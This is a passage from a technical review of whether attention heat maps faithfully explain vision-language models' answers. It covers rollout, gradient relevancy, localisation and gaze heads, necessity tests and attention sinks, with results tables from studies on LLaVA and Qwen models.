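| Recurrent network, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent network, uniform attention | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple classifier, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple classifier, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple classifier, recurrent network's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
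| Simple classifier, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

For all four tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained adversarial networks whose attention was far from the original model's but whose predictions differed from that model's by only 0.014 to 0.036 on average. Their F1 scores were also about the same. This partly supports Jain and Wallace, although their search on single examples had greatly exaggerated how freely the weights can vary.

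The simple classifier mostly did poorly with the adversaries' weights, and on the reviews it did worse with them than with uniform weights. It did better with the original weights than with those it learned itself, so training had taught the recurrent network to attend to words that matter for the task. But this shows only that the words are useful to some model. The test doesn't settle the question of faithfulness, which is whether the recurrent network based a particular prediction on those words.

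The adversarial method may also be less successful on tasks closer to visual question answering. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method failed to produce different attention weights in either question answering or inference between sentences. A question narrows down which parts of a text or image are relevant, which may leave less room to change the weights than when a model classifies a whole review.

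### From text classifiers to models that read images

A vision-language model has hundreds of attention heads, while the networks of 2019 had one attention layer and much shorter inputs. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki write that its attention maps may be diffuse, vary greatly between layers and heads, or highlight attention sinks and irrelevant regions.

For a single head, length alone guarantees that other weights would give exactly the same output. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved this for transformers, the family of layered attention models to which both BERT and the language model in LLaVA-1.5 belong. The proof applies whenever a sequence has more tokens than a head's content vectors have independent dimensions. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a head has 128 such dimensions and the image has 576 tokens. A set of changes $\delta_j$ to the weights on the image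 leaves the head's output and its image attention share untouched if

$$\sum_{j=1}^{576} \delta_j\, v_j W_O = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{576} \delta_j = 0$$

These amount to at most 129 equations in 576 unknowns, so the map can change in at least 447 independent ways without affecting the answer. Softmax weights are always positive, so they stay valid if the changes are small enough.

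Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to edited weights applies here too, so *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts only the alternatives that the head could compute from its own queries and keys. Brunner and colleagues corrected the weights by subtracting the part that cannot affect the output. In BERT, this removed the peak of attention on the tokens that separate passages, which Kobayashi and colleagues found to have small contribution norms. The corrected weights may be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) avoids this with a correction that keeps them a probability distribution.

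Mixing across layers is a more practical problem, because a heat map displays the weights on one layer's vectors over the original patches. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each word contributes to the vector at its own position in BERT. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. In the last two layers, another word contributed more than the original one at about 30% of positions. Yet a simple learned conversion could still recover the original word from 93% of the final vectors. A late token can keep the identity of its word even when most of its content comes from other tokens. Image tokens can mix even more, because they exchange information in the vision encoder before they enter the language model.

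A model may also have several routes to the same answer. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph. They cut off heads from the image by replacing the image's keys and values with averages. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, for 80% of the photographs, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the effect on the answer's score. They then cut off many different sets of heads and fitted a linear model to the resulting scores to estimate each head's contribution. These estimates did not correlate significantly with the share of attention each head gave the image. In the LLaVA models, heads in the early layers gave the image much attention but contributed little.

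The location of attention explained answers better than its amount. Kim and colleagues estimated each image token's contribution in the same way and found that it correlated 0.70 with the token's attention weight in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Some background tokens mattered, and many tokens with high weights did not. This was an easy test for attention because each picture had one main object and the analysis included only correct answers. Still, the result suggests that the weak correlations found in recurrent text networks don't transfer unchanged to attention over images.

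### Tracing attention back through the layers

If the trouble is mixing, one remedy is to follow the weights back to the original input. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, first averages the heads in each layer $l$ to give a matrix $A^{(l)}$. It then adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent what each token keeps of its own content, and multiplies the layers together:

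$$\hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)} \hat A^{(1)}$$

Suppose that in layer 1 a sky patch gives 0.6 of its attention to a dog patch and 0.4 to itself, while the dog patch and the last text token attend only to themselves. In layer 2, the last token gives 0.8 of its attention to the sky, 0.1 to the dog and 0.1 to itself, so the sky's weight in the raw layer 2 map is eight times the dog's. Rollout accounts for the residual connection by halving every attention weight and adding 0.5 to each token's weight on itself, then multiplies the layers together. The dog receives 0.05 directly and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 through the sky, for a total of 0.17. The sky receives 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, which is less than twice the dog's total.

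Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout on a six-layer text model that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and measured the effect on the prediction. In the last layer, the rank correlation with this effect was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. The improvement was much smaller in a larger pretrained model that classified the sentiment of film reviews, where the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

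Rollout still uses only weights, so it ignores the size and direction of the contents. It also treats all heads alike and always counts attention and a token's own content equally. Abnar and Zuidema warn that it needs correction in models with a causal mask, where early tokens accumulate attention simply because more tokens can see them. LLaVA-1.5 has such a mask and places its image tokens near the start, so an uncorrected rollout could overstate the image's role. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) presents rollout as a diagnostic of how attention spreads information through a network, not as a faithful explanation of its predictions.

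### Weighting attention by its effect on the answer

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, brought the answer into the calculation. For the answer to be explained, their method takes the gradient of its score with respect to every attention weight. It multiplies each weight by its gradient, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads:

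$$\bar A = \mathrm{mean}_h\big[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\big], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$$

The relevancy map $R$ starts as the identity matrix, and each layer adds to it. The method multiplies each attention weight by its gradient and sets negative products to zero. A weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 2 contributes 0.2, while a weight of 0.8 with a gradient of −0.5 contributes nothing, because raising it would make the answer less likely. Since the gradients depend on the answer, two possible answers to the same question can have different maps, which isn't possible with raw attention or rollout. Models with separate cross-attention layers need further update rules. The method simplifies the one in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), an earlier paper by the same researchers, which also required relevance scores from every other part of the network.

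Chefer and colleagues tested the maps on 10,000 visual questions with two older image-and-text models, LXMERT and VisualBERT. LXMERT kept most of its accuracy after they removed over 80% of the image tokens, starting with the least relevant. They also used relevancy maps to outline objects that a detection model had found. The outlines had an average precision of 13.1, compared with 5.6 for raw attention and 0.1 for rollout. In a plain image classifier, however, rollout ranked patches more accurately than raw attention but less accurately than relevancy.

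Neither repair shows that an ordinary attention heat map explains the model's answer. Relevancy's advantage comes from gradients, which are not in the attention weights. Shen reports that gradient weighting also gives more faithful maps than earlier methods in models that generate text.

### Regions that count against the answer

Attention weights are never negative, so a heat map of them cannot show whether a region supports an answer or counts against it. Suppose a model answers "dog" even though the animal has pointed, fox-like ears. The ears may receive a lot of attention and strongly affect the answer, but covering them would make the model more confident in that answer.

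*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this happens. The test removes the part of the input with the largest absolute weight and checks the model's confidence in its original answer. If the weight was positive and confidence rises, the explanation violates faithfulness. The results are averaged over three ways of removing that part, because removal can produce inputs unlike anything the model saw in training.

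The table below gives the averages for LXMERT and VisualBERT. The middle column shows how far confidence fell, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the highest-ranked 5% to 50% of the input was removed. The last column shows the rank correlation with measured importance, ignoring sign.

| Explanation | Violations | Fall in confidence | Correlation with importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 46.8% | 0.028 | 0.000 |
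| Raw attention, last layer | 45.4% | 0.136 | 0.360 |
| Attention times content length | 42.3% | 0.146 | 0.136 |
| Attention rollout | 43.4% | 0.073 | 0.105 |
| Chefer and colleagues' relevancy | 21.2% | 0.318 | 0.434 |

The part with the highest attention weight counted against the answer almost as often as a random part did. Multiplying the weight by the length of the content, as the contribution norm does, hardly helped, because neither can be negative. But raw attention was far better than random weights on the other two measures, and it was better than rollout. It carried information about how much parts of the input mattered, but almost none about whether they counted for or against the answer.

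An experiment on VQAv2 supports the same conclusion. Raw attention had a violation rate of 40%. Multiplying the weights by only the sign of the gradient reduced the rate to 27%, and multiplying by the full gradient reduced it to 6%.

The violation rate is a harsh measure because a tiny rise in confidence counts as much as a large one. It also scores each whole map only by its highest point. Liu and colleagues note that lower-ranked parts often did push in the direction their weights indicated.

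### How far the critique reaches

The critique means that a single heat map does not prove what produced an answer. A bright region over a dog does not show that the answer depended on the dog, that the dog counted in favour of it, or that the model would have answered differently with a different map.

Mixing also weakens the best argument for the opposing view, that a token cannot draw much from image tokens to which it gives almost no weight. This is true of tokens, but by a late layer each image token may carry information about other patches of the photograph. A dark region over the dog in that layer's attention map therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the dog.

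These findings do not show that models can do without attention to the image, or that attention maps are arbitrary. In Mann and colleagues' experiments, masking the top 30% of patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 points. The critique is also compatible with attention falling on the right region most of the time, as the cropping experiments in *MLLMs Know Where to Look* suggest it can. Most of the critique's evidence comes from single attention layers or from weights averaged over many heads, so particular heads in a large model may still reliably show what the model is using.

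## The case that only some attention heads are informative

Averaging attention over all of a model's heads gives every head equal weight, whether or not it is informative. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, averaged LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention from a phrase to the image and got a sparse, noisy map that didn't show where the named object was. But the maps of a few individual heads consistently fell on the object across images. The third view of attention weights is based on these heads.

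However, in a model with a thousand heads, one will highlight the right region in almost any picture by luck. The claim that only some heads are informative therefore needs a rule that selects those heads before anyone sees the picture, and evidence that the model's answers depend on them.

### Localisation heads

Kang and colleagues looked for localisation heads, whose attention maps reliably fall on the object named in the text. They ran each model on 1,000 RefCOCO images, each paired with a phrase describing one object. For every head outside the first two layers, they took the attention from the last text token to the image tokens and applied two criteria.

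One criterion is the attention sum, the share of a head's attention that goes to image tokens. Most heads give the image little attention, so Kang and colleagues kept only those above a threshold (0.24 for LLaVA-1.5-7B).

The other criterion, spatial entropy, measures how scattered a head's map is. A program marks every patch with more than the map's average weight and groups adjoining marked patches into clusters $C_1, \dots, C_N$. If $p_n$ is the share of marked patches in cluster $C_n$, the spatial entropy is

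$$H = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n \log p_n$$

A map with a single cluster of 12 patches has an entropy of 0, while one with four clusters of three patches each has an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39. For each image, Kang and colleagues noted which ten of the remaining heads had the lowest entropy. They then ranked the heads by how often each was among the ten.

This ranking uses no human-drawn boxes or outlines, and a compact cluster could fall on the wrong object. But the heads that appeared most often also matched the human-drawn outlines best, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model examined.

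To locate an object, the program smooths the attention maps of the top three heads, adds them together, keeps the bright area and draws a box around it. A separate segmentation program can turn the box into an outline. The table shows results on RefCOCO's validation images. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the human-drawn box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The outline score measures overlap similarly.

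| Method | Correct boxes (%) | Outline score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method without training | 65.0 | 35.2 |
| Three heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.5 | 74.2 |
| Three heads of LLaVA-1.5-13B | 87.2 | 76.1 |
| Vision-language models trained for the task (Shikra-7B for boxes, LISA-7B for outlines) | 87.0 | 74.1 |

Across the ten models that Kang and colleagues tested, three heads gave correct boxes between 73.2% and 87.2% of the time. The best specially trained models still did better, with 92.8% for boxes and 83.6% for outlines.

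The average outline score over the ten models rose from 64.5% with one head to 67.1% with three, then fell to 58.9% with five. Choosing the heads well also required both criteria, attention sum and entropy. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, heads chosen by attention sum alone gave 23.9% correct boxes, and heads chosen by entropy alone gave 31.3%. Choosing the three best heads separately for each picture gave 67.4%, compared with 87.2% for a fixed set. This is good evidence that the fixed heads were not selected by luck, because heads that did well by chance would not keep doing well on new pictures.

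These results show that some heads locate the target, but not that the model uses it as evidence. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that blocking localisation heads harmed a model's own predicted boxes less than blocking heads chosen by how much they attend from the output tokens to the target.

### Gaze heads

*Gaze Heads* selects heads by whether their attention moves when the question changes. The experimenters gave Qwen3-VL-8B comic strips of six panels and asked what was happening in the first panel, then the second, and so on. For each head, they measured the attention weight $A_{k,j}$ that the last prompt token put on panel $j$ when the question was about panel $k$. The gaze score is the average weight on the panel in question:

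$$\text{gaze score} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

A head that always puts 0.3 of its weight on the panel named in the question scores 0.3, while a head that always puts 0.3 on the first panel scores only 0.05, even though its attention map may be just as compact. The experimenters averaged each head's scores over 500 strips and kept the top 100 of the model's 1,152 heads. Most of those 100 are in layers 20 to 28.

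They then tested whether these heads could control the answer. On 500 new strips, they forced all the image attention of the 100 heads onto one panel and asked the model for the main event in the strip. Another language model judged which panel the answer described best. It chose the target panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 14.6% when they redirected 100 other heads and 16.7% expected from guessing. Redirecting every head produced gibberish. Localisation heads gave some control, but less than gaze heads. The 100 heads also worked on ordinary photographs, where the model named the object in the target region 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% for other heads.

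The method worked much less well in the LLaVA family. In LLaVA-1.5-13B it reached only 39.0%, although three of that model's heads are enough to locate objects with 87.2% accuracy. Accurate localisation therefore doesn't guarantee control over the answer. *Gaze Heads* suggests that the difference may depend on whether the vision encoder was trained together with the language model, as it was in the models where steering worked best.

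Steering shows what happens when the heads are forced to attend elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the model relies on them in an ordinary run. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) examined this with pictures of a row of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" They ran the model on two pictures whose answers lay in different panels, and copied the queries of selected heads from the first run into the second. If those heads determine which panel the model takes the letter from, the second run should give the letter from the second picture that is in the same position as the first picture's answer.

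This happened in 74.0% of cases with 32 heads that Gandikota and colleagues had found by measuring each head's effect on the answer. It happened in 64.2% with the 100 heads from the earlier comic-strip experiment, and never with 32 random heads from the same layers. The 100 heads included 23 of the 32 that Gandikota and colleagues had found.

However, blocking the 32 heads' attention to the image left 88.2% of the answers correct. Tokens between the name of the shape and the end of the prompt had also taken in the letter, and only 2.6% of answers stayed correct when the experimenters blocked that route too. In the reverse experiment, only the shape's token and the 32 heads at the last token could attend to the image. The model still answered correctly in 95.1% of cases, compared with 4.8% when random heads replaced the 32. The heads were thus nearly enough to produce the answer, but the model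 could usually answer correctly without them.

Gandikota and colleagues also found 16 "binding heads" in layers 15 to 21. These heads match the named shape to its panel at the shape's own token, so the gaze score can miss them because it measures attention only from the last token.

### Heads selected by their effect

Researchers can first find the heads that affect the answer and then check where those heads attend, instead of starting from attention maps. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) did this in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* with a method called NOTICE, which uses pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as a puppy and a goat each lying on grass. They ran the model on the goat image, replaced one head's output with the same head's output from the puppy run, and measured how far the scores shifted towards "puppy". They also ran a version that changed the words of the question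 instead of the image.

Golovanevsky and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with BLIP, an older model that has separate cross-attention layers. In BLIP, three cross-attention heads had large effects across objects, the states of objects and facial expressions. One attended to the named object and, for questions about anger, to the mouth. Another directed attention away from the named object, and the third moved attention away from a few uninformative patches with extreme weights. In LLaVA, seven heads had large effects for both image and text changes, but all seven only moved attention away from uninformative patches of this kind. They concluded that BLIP's cross-attention heads ground text in the image and LLaVA's self-attention heads do not.

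This finding may be compatible with the discovery of localisation heads in the same LLaVA model, because the experiments examined different heads at different tokens. Kang and colleagues measured attention from the end of the descriptive phrase. Golovanevsky and colleagues examined LLaVA at the marker that opens its reply, by which point the image content may already have been transferred to the question tokens. They also assigned functions only to the seven heads that mattered for both kinds of change, not to another twelve that mattered only when the image changed. Their result shows that some influential heads don't localise objects, but other heads in LLaVA still might.

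In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) made finer edits, changing only one object, attribute or relation in a photograph, for example by turning a red object green. These edits helped them trace which layers carried each kind of information. To test individual heads, they replaced one head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer. "Positive" heads are those whose replacement most lowers the probability of the right answer on questions the model had answered correctly, and "negative" heads are those whose replacement most raises that probability on questions it had got wrong.

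The table shows accuracy on yes/no questions from GQA, a collection of questions about photographs.

| Change to the model | LLaVA-1.5-7B (%) | InstructBLIP-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 87.0 |
| Remove ten random heads | 84.6 | 87.3 |
| Remove the ten most positive heads | 82.3 | 82.3 |
| Remove the ten most negative heads | 88.5 | 90.9 |
| Strengthen positive heads and weaken negative ones | 89.5 | 91.7 |

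Positive heads tended to attend to the relevant object and negative heads to distracting background. A map averaged over both can therefore highlight the distracting background. The positive heads differed between questions about objects, attributes and relations, while several negative heads were the same for all three.

Wang and colleagues measured these gains on the same questions they used to find the heads, which makes the gains look larger than they would be on other questions. When they applied the same changes to LLaVA on the adversarial version of POPE, accuracy rose only from 83.5% to 84.3%. Replacing a head's output also removes any information the head took from the text, so the effect may not come from the head's attention to the image.

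### Does the model need the heads that a score finds?

The most direct test of attention-based selection comes from Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* A discovery score ranks heads by how much attention they give a known target region. Kadir and Sonntag varied three choices that go into such a score:

- the question, which either gives the target's position ("the third panel from the left") or describes it ("Find the truck")
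- the tokens whose attention counts, which are the last prompt token, the question tokens or the answer tokens
- the pictures, which are comic panels or photographs

This gave 12 scores, including the one from *Gaze Heads*, and each selected 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. Two scores that differed only in the pictures typically shared 84 heads. Those that differed only in the question shared 55, and those that differed only in the tokens shared 49. Scores from two random halves of the same data shared at least 96, so these differences are not noise. Two researchers who both report "the heads that attend to the relevant region" can therefore mean largely different heads.

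To find out which sets the model needs, Kadir and Sonntag blocked each set's attention to all image tokens while the model answered a multiple-choice question about what a photograph showed. They did this once with a matched image, which contained the right answer, and once with a mismatched image, which contained none of the options. If $P$ is the probability of the right answer and $P^{-S}$ the probability after blocking head set $S$, the necessity contrast is

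$$\text{NCS}(S) = \big(P_{\text{matched}} - P^{-S}_{\text{matched}}\big) - \big(P_{\text{mismatched}} - P^{-S}_{\text{mismatched}}\big)$$

For one set, blocking lowered the probability from 0.995 to 0.883 with the matched image and raised it from 0.217 to 0.230 with the mismatched one. The contrast is 0.112 − (−0.013) = 0.125.

The subtraction is meant to remove damage unrelated to the relevant image content. But the model is already close to guessing on mismatched images, so general damage can hardly lower its score there. Kadir and Sonntag therefore also compared each discovered set with at least 20 random sets that matched its number of heads in each layer. They also blocked sets likely to cause general damage, including whole layers and 400 random heads, and none of these scored above 0.025.

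The table gives the necessity contrast for the 12 discovered sets. The random sets averaged within 0.004 of zero.

| Question and tokens used to find the heads | Found on comics | Found on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Position, last token (*Gaze Heads*) | −0.009 | −0.002 |
| Position, answer tokens | 0.017 | 0.038 |
| Position, question tokens | 0.043 | 0.036 |
| Description, last token | 0.002 | −0.002 |
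| Description, answer tokens | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| Description, question tokens | 0.116 | 0.126 |

All four sets found from question tokens beat all their random sets, as did three of the four found from answer tokens. No set found from the last token did. Only the two sets in the bottom row, which each beat 250 random sets, remained significant after correction for testing 12 scores. The other sets were each compared with only 20 random sets, too few for any of them to pass this correction.

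The effect arose where the model processes the question. Blocking the best set only at the question and option tokens gave a contrast of 0.140, while blocking it only at the last token gave zero. But which tokens' attention is most useful may depend on the task, since Park and colleagues found that answer tokens worked better than prompt tokens when the model had to output a box.

Choosing heads by their image attention share worked less well than choosing them by score. The 100 heads with the most attention on the image had a contrast of −0.002, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that this share doesn't track a head's contribution. Attention to the right region isn't always enough either. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) selected heads that link an object in one image to its counterpart in another. Disrupting those links changed Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on a semantic comparison task by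 at most 3.6 percentage points.

A second experiment by Kadir and Sonntag tested whether the model needs the selected heads to see the relevant part of an image. They arranged four photographs in a grid and hid one at a time from the selected heads, leaving it visible to all the others. For every set of heads found from question or answer tokens, hiding the relevant photograph lowered the probability of the right answer by 0.18 to 0.38 more than hiding another one did. For sets found from the last token, the difference was at most 0.007. Greying out the photographs, which hides them from the whole model, gave a difference of 0.716.

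Steering gave a very different result. Kadir and Sonntag forced each set's attention onto either the right photograph or a wrong one and compared the probability of the right answer. At the strength used in *Gaze Heads*, none of the 12 sets steered better than its random sets, whose scores ranged from −0.34 to 0.84. *Gaze Heads* had used only one random set for comparison, which could have scored anywhere in such a range. *Gaze Heads* also used a different task, asking for a free description of a comic rather than a letter. But in a small trial with much weaker steering, three of the four sets tested, including the *Gaze Heads* set found on comics, beat all five of their random sets. Very strong steering may disrupt the model so much that it hides real differences between heads.

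The necessity results partly carried over to other models. In Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B, the heads selected by the best type of score also beat all their random comparison sets, with smaller contrasts of 0.054 and 0.029. In five further models, every set of heads selected using question or answer tokens beat the one random set used for comparison. In one of these models, Qwen3.5-9B, the last-token set did about as well as the others, so last-token sets do not fail in every model.

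### What the view concedes and what would defeat it

Proponents of this view agree with those who read attention as grounding that some maps do find the object, and that attention to the relevant region can matter for the answer. They also agree with the critics that an average map is not an explanation and that even a well-placed map needs experimental support. But they have to accept that the model does not depend entirely on any small set of heads. After Kadir and Sonntag blocked the 100 heads the model needed most, it still gave the right answer a probability of 0.88.

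The view that only some heads are informative would be wrong if heads selected on one set of pictures were no more necessary on new pictures than random heads from the same layers. Heads selected by last-token scores mostly fail this test, but those selected by question-token scores pass it. The view would also be wrong if the model needed the selected heads but the regions they highlighted made no difference. The grid experiment is evidence that the regions do matter, although it covers one model and 120 simple grids.

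A more serious problem is that the informative heads may change with the question. Wang and colleagues found different positive heads for objects, attributes and relations, and Gandikota and colleagues found partly different heads when the model had to name a shape or a drawn object instead of a letter. If every kind of question requires its own search for informative heads, an auditor with an unfamiliar question would not know which of a thousand attention maps to trust.

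## Attention sinks: when high weight carries little information

Even a head that reliably attends to the named object may also give high weight to a patch of sky or bare wall for every word in the question. Such patches, called attention sinks, are one of the best-understood reasons why a bright spot on a heat map can carry little information.

Sinks arise because a head's weights must sum to 1 even when no token matches the query. Suppose a head compares a text token with 100 others. One of them, the sink, has a match score of 1 whatever the query, and the other 99 each score −4. The softmax function gives the sink a weight of 0.60 and the others about 0.004 each. Now suppose one of those 99, an image patch, matches the query and scores 2 instead. The patch gets a weight of 0.62 and the sink's weight drops to 0.23, although its score is still 1.

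### Sinks in language models

The term "attention sink" comes from research on long conversations, where a language model can't keep the keys and values of every earlier token in memory. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that keeping only the most recent ones makes the model's predictions much worse. They measured this with perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts each next word. On a long book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

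The content of those four tokens hardly mattered, since replacing them with line breaks gave 5.60. Xiao and colleagues concluded that the model puts unneeded attention weight on the first tokens. Every later token can attend to them, so training can easily turn them into sinks. Blocking attention to the first token therefore changes the model drastically and can't serve as a neutral control.

The sum-to-one rule may not be the only cause of attention sinks. Xiao and colleagues also trained a small model with a modified softmax that lets the weights sum to less than 1. The model still needed several initial tokens to reach its best perplexity.

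In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined why some tokens attract weight from every query. In LLaMA2-7B, the base for LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model, coordinates 1415 and 2533 of the token vectors have very large values at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,000, or 10,000 times the median. These massive activations appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. Once the vectors are normalised before attention, these activations dominate such a token's vector, so its key is almost the same in any text. Its match scores are slightly positive, while many scores between ordinary tokens are negative.

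The sink's value is nearly constant too. If $C$ is the set of sink tokens, the output of a head splits into two parts:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \in C} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j W_O \;+\; \sum_{j \notin C} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j W_O$$

Sun and colleagues found that the sinks' contribution to the attention output was almost identical for every receiving token and very similar across texts. It works like a constant added to the output, so it carries no information about the input, but the model may still depend on it. Setting four massive activations to zero cut LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average values instead left accuracy at 68.94%.

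When Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in each head, it developed no massive activations and performed as well as the standard model. This suggests that models develop sinks because standard attention has no built-in constant term.

### Sinks in vision encoders

Vision encoders have no causal mask, so every position is visible to the same number of tokens. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) notes that their sinks often appear at patches with little meaningful content. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) studied these sinks in DINOv2, an encoder that learns from images without labels or captions. About 2% of its patch tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. Most of these tokens were in uniform background areas, where a patch closely resembles its neighbours.

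Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single patch tokens to find out what these long vectors held. The classifiers recovered a patch's position in the image 22.8% of the time from a long vector and 41.7% from an ordinary one. On a benchmark of aircraft types, however, they identified the aircraft in 79.1% of images from one long vector, compared with 17.1% from an ordinary one. Darcet and colleagues inferred that the encoder reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. They then trained encoders with registers, extra tokens that belong to no patch, and the long vectors disappeared from the patches.

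Sun and colleagues interpreted registers differently. They replaced every register's vector at every layer with its average over 10,000 images, which erased any information specific to the image. The largest encoder still classified 87.0% of images correctly, the same as before. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) likewise suggests that registers may mainly serve to hold large activations.

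Both results can be right. The classifiers detected information in patch tokens, whereas the replacement test examined whether an encoder with registers needs the variation in those tokens to classify an image. An encoder may store information it doesn't need for its own task, and a language model that receives the patch tokens might still use that information.

### Visual sink tokens in LLaVA-1.5

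In *See What You Are Told*, Kang and colleagues traced irrelevant bright spots in the attention maps of vision-language models to the same mechanism. Whether the word was "knife" or "cup", LLaVA-1.5-7B gave high weight to the same unrelated patches of a picture. The vectors of these image tokens had massive activations in coordinates 1415 and 2533, as did the vector of the first text token. The coordinates depend on the language model, and in LLaVA-1.5-13B they are 2100 and 4743.

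Kang and colleagues turned this into a score for identifying visual sink tokens. For a token vector $x$ with $D$ coordinates, it is

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \{1415,\,2533\}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{m=1}^{D} x_m^2}}$$

A vector whose coordinates are all the same size scores 1. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, where $D$ is 4,096, a vector with all its length in coordinate 1415 would score 64. On 100 test questions, the image tokens with high attention weights fell into two clearly separate groups, one with low scores and one with high. Kang and colleagues set the threshold at 20, at which a single coordinate accounts for about a tenth of the vector's squared length.

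Sink tokens usually lie in the background, but only slightly more often than image tokens in general. In one collection of photographs with outlined objects, 90.5% of sink tokens were in the background, compared with 82.9% of all image tokens. In another collection, the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%.

To test whether the model relies on the sinks, Kang and colleagues set the text tokens' attention to them to zero while LLaVA-1.5-7B answered POPE questions. Performance barely changed, whereas blocking the same number of randomly chosen image tokens lowered it substantially. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because forcing weights to zero puts the model in states that did not occur in training, and because they drew new random tokens at each layer, while the sinks stay largely the same across layers.

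The contribution norms are consistent with the blocking test. On the same benchmark, visual sink tokens added much less to the text tokens than the average image token did. For example, a sink with a weight of 0.60 and content of length 0.1 would contribute 0.06. A relevant patch with a weight of 0.10 and content of length 2 would contribute 0.20, even though the sink is six times as bright on the heat map.

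### Redistributing the weight

If sinks contribute so little, their attention weight might be more useful elsewhere. Kang and colleagues built Visual Attention Redistribution on this idea. The method changes the attention weights while the model runs and needs no further training.

It begins by selecting heads. A head must give at least 0.2 of its weight to image tokens, and enough of that weight must fall outside the visual sinks. With $V$ for the image tokens and $S$ for the visual sinks among them, the condition is

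$$r = \frac{\sum_{j \in V \setminus S} \alpha_{ij}}{\sum_{j \in V} \alpha_{ij}} \;\ge\; \rho$$

The threshold $\rho$ is 0.8 for general questions, 0.5 for tests of hallucination such as POPE, and 0.9 for tests of visual detail and spatial relations. In each selected head, the method takes 60% of the weight on every sink, including text sinks, and divides it among the other image tokens in proportion to their existing weights.

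Take a head with these weights:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Text sink | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Visual sink | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Dog patches | 0.20 | 0.335 |
| Other image patches | 0.20 | 0.335 |
| Other text | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The ratio $r$ is 0.40/0.45, or 0.89, so the head qualifies for general questions. The method frees 60% of 0.45, which is 0.27, and the dog patches get half of it. The weights on the other non-sink patches grow by the same factor, so the dog stands out no more than before. The method gives the image more weight but does not correct how that weight is divided among the non-sink patches.

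In LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, rose from 62.0% to 63.5%. Accuracy on MMVP, which uses pairs of images that the vision encoder represents very similarly, rose from 3.3% to 9.3%. MMVP has only 300 images, so the six-point gain corresponds to 18 of them. In the newer Qwen2-VL-7B, GQA accuracy rose only from 64.5% to 64.7%, and MMVP accuracy from 52.1% to 55.6%. Kang and colleagues also chose the settings using a random tenth of the questions from some of the test benchmarks, which may slightly inflate the smallest gains.

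When Kang and colleagues applied the method without head selection, redistributing the weight in all heads, LLaVA-1.5-7B could no longer produce responses and scored 0.0 on POPE and the two other benchmarks they tried. This suggests that the weight on sinks is not simply spare capacity. A head that puts most of its weight on a sink adds nearly the same small vector each time. Moving that weight to image patches probably makes hundreds of heads add image content where later layers were trained to receive almost nothing.

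### Sinks that carry information about the whole image

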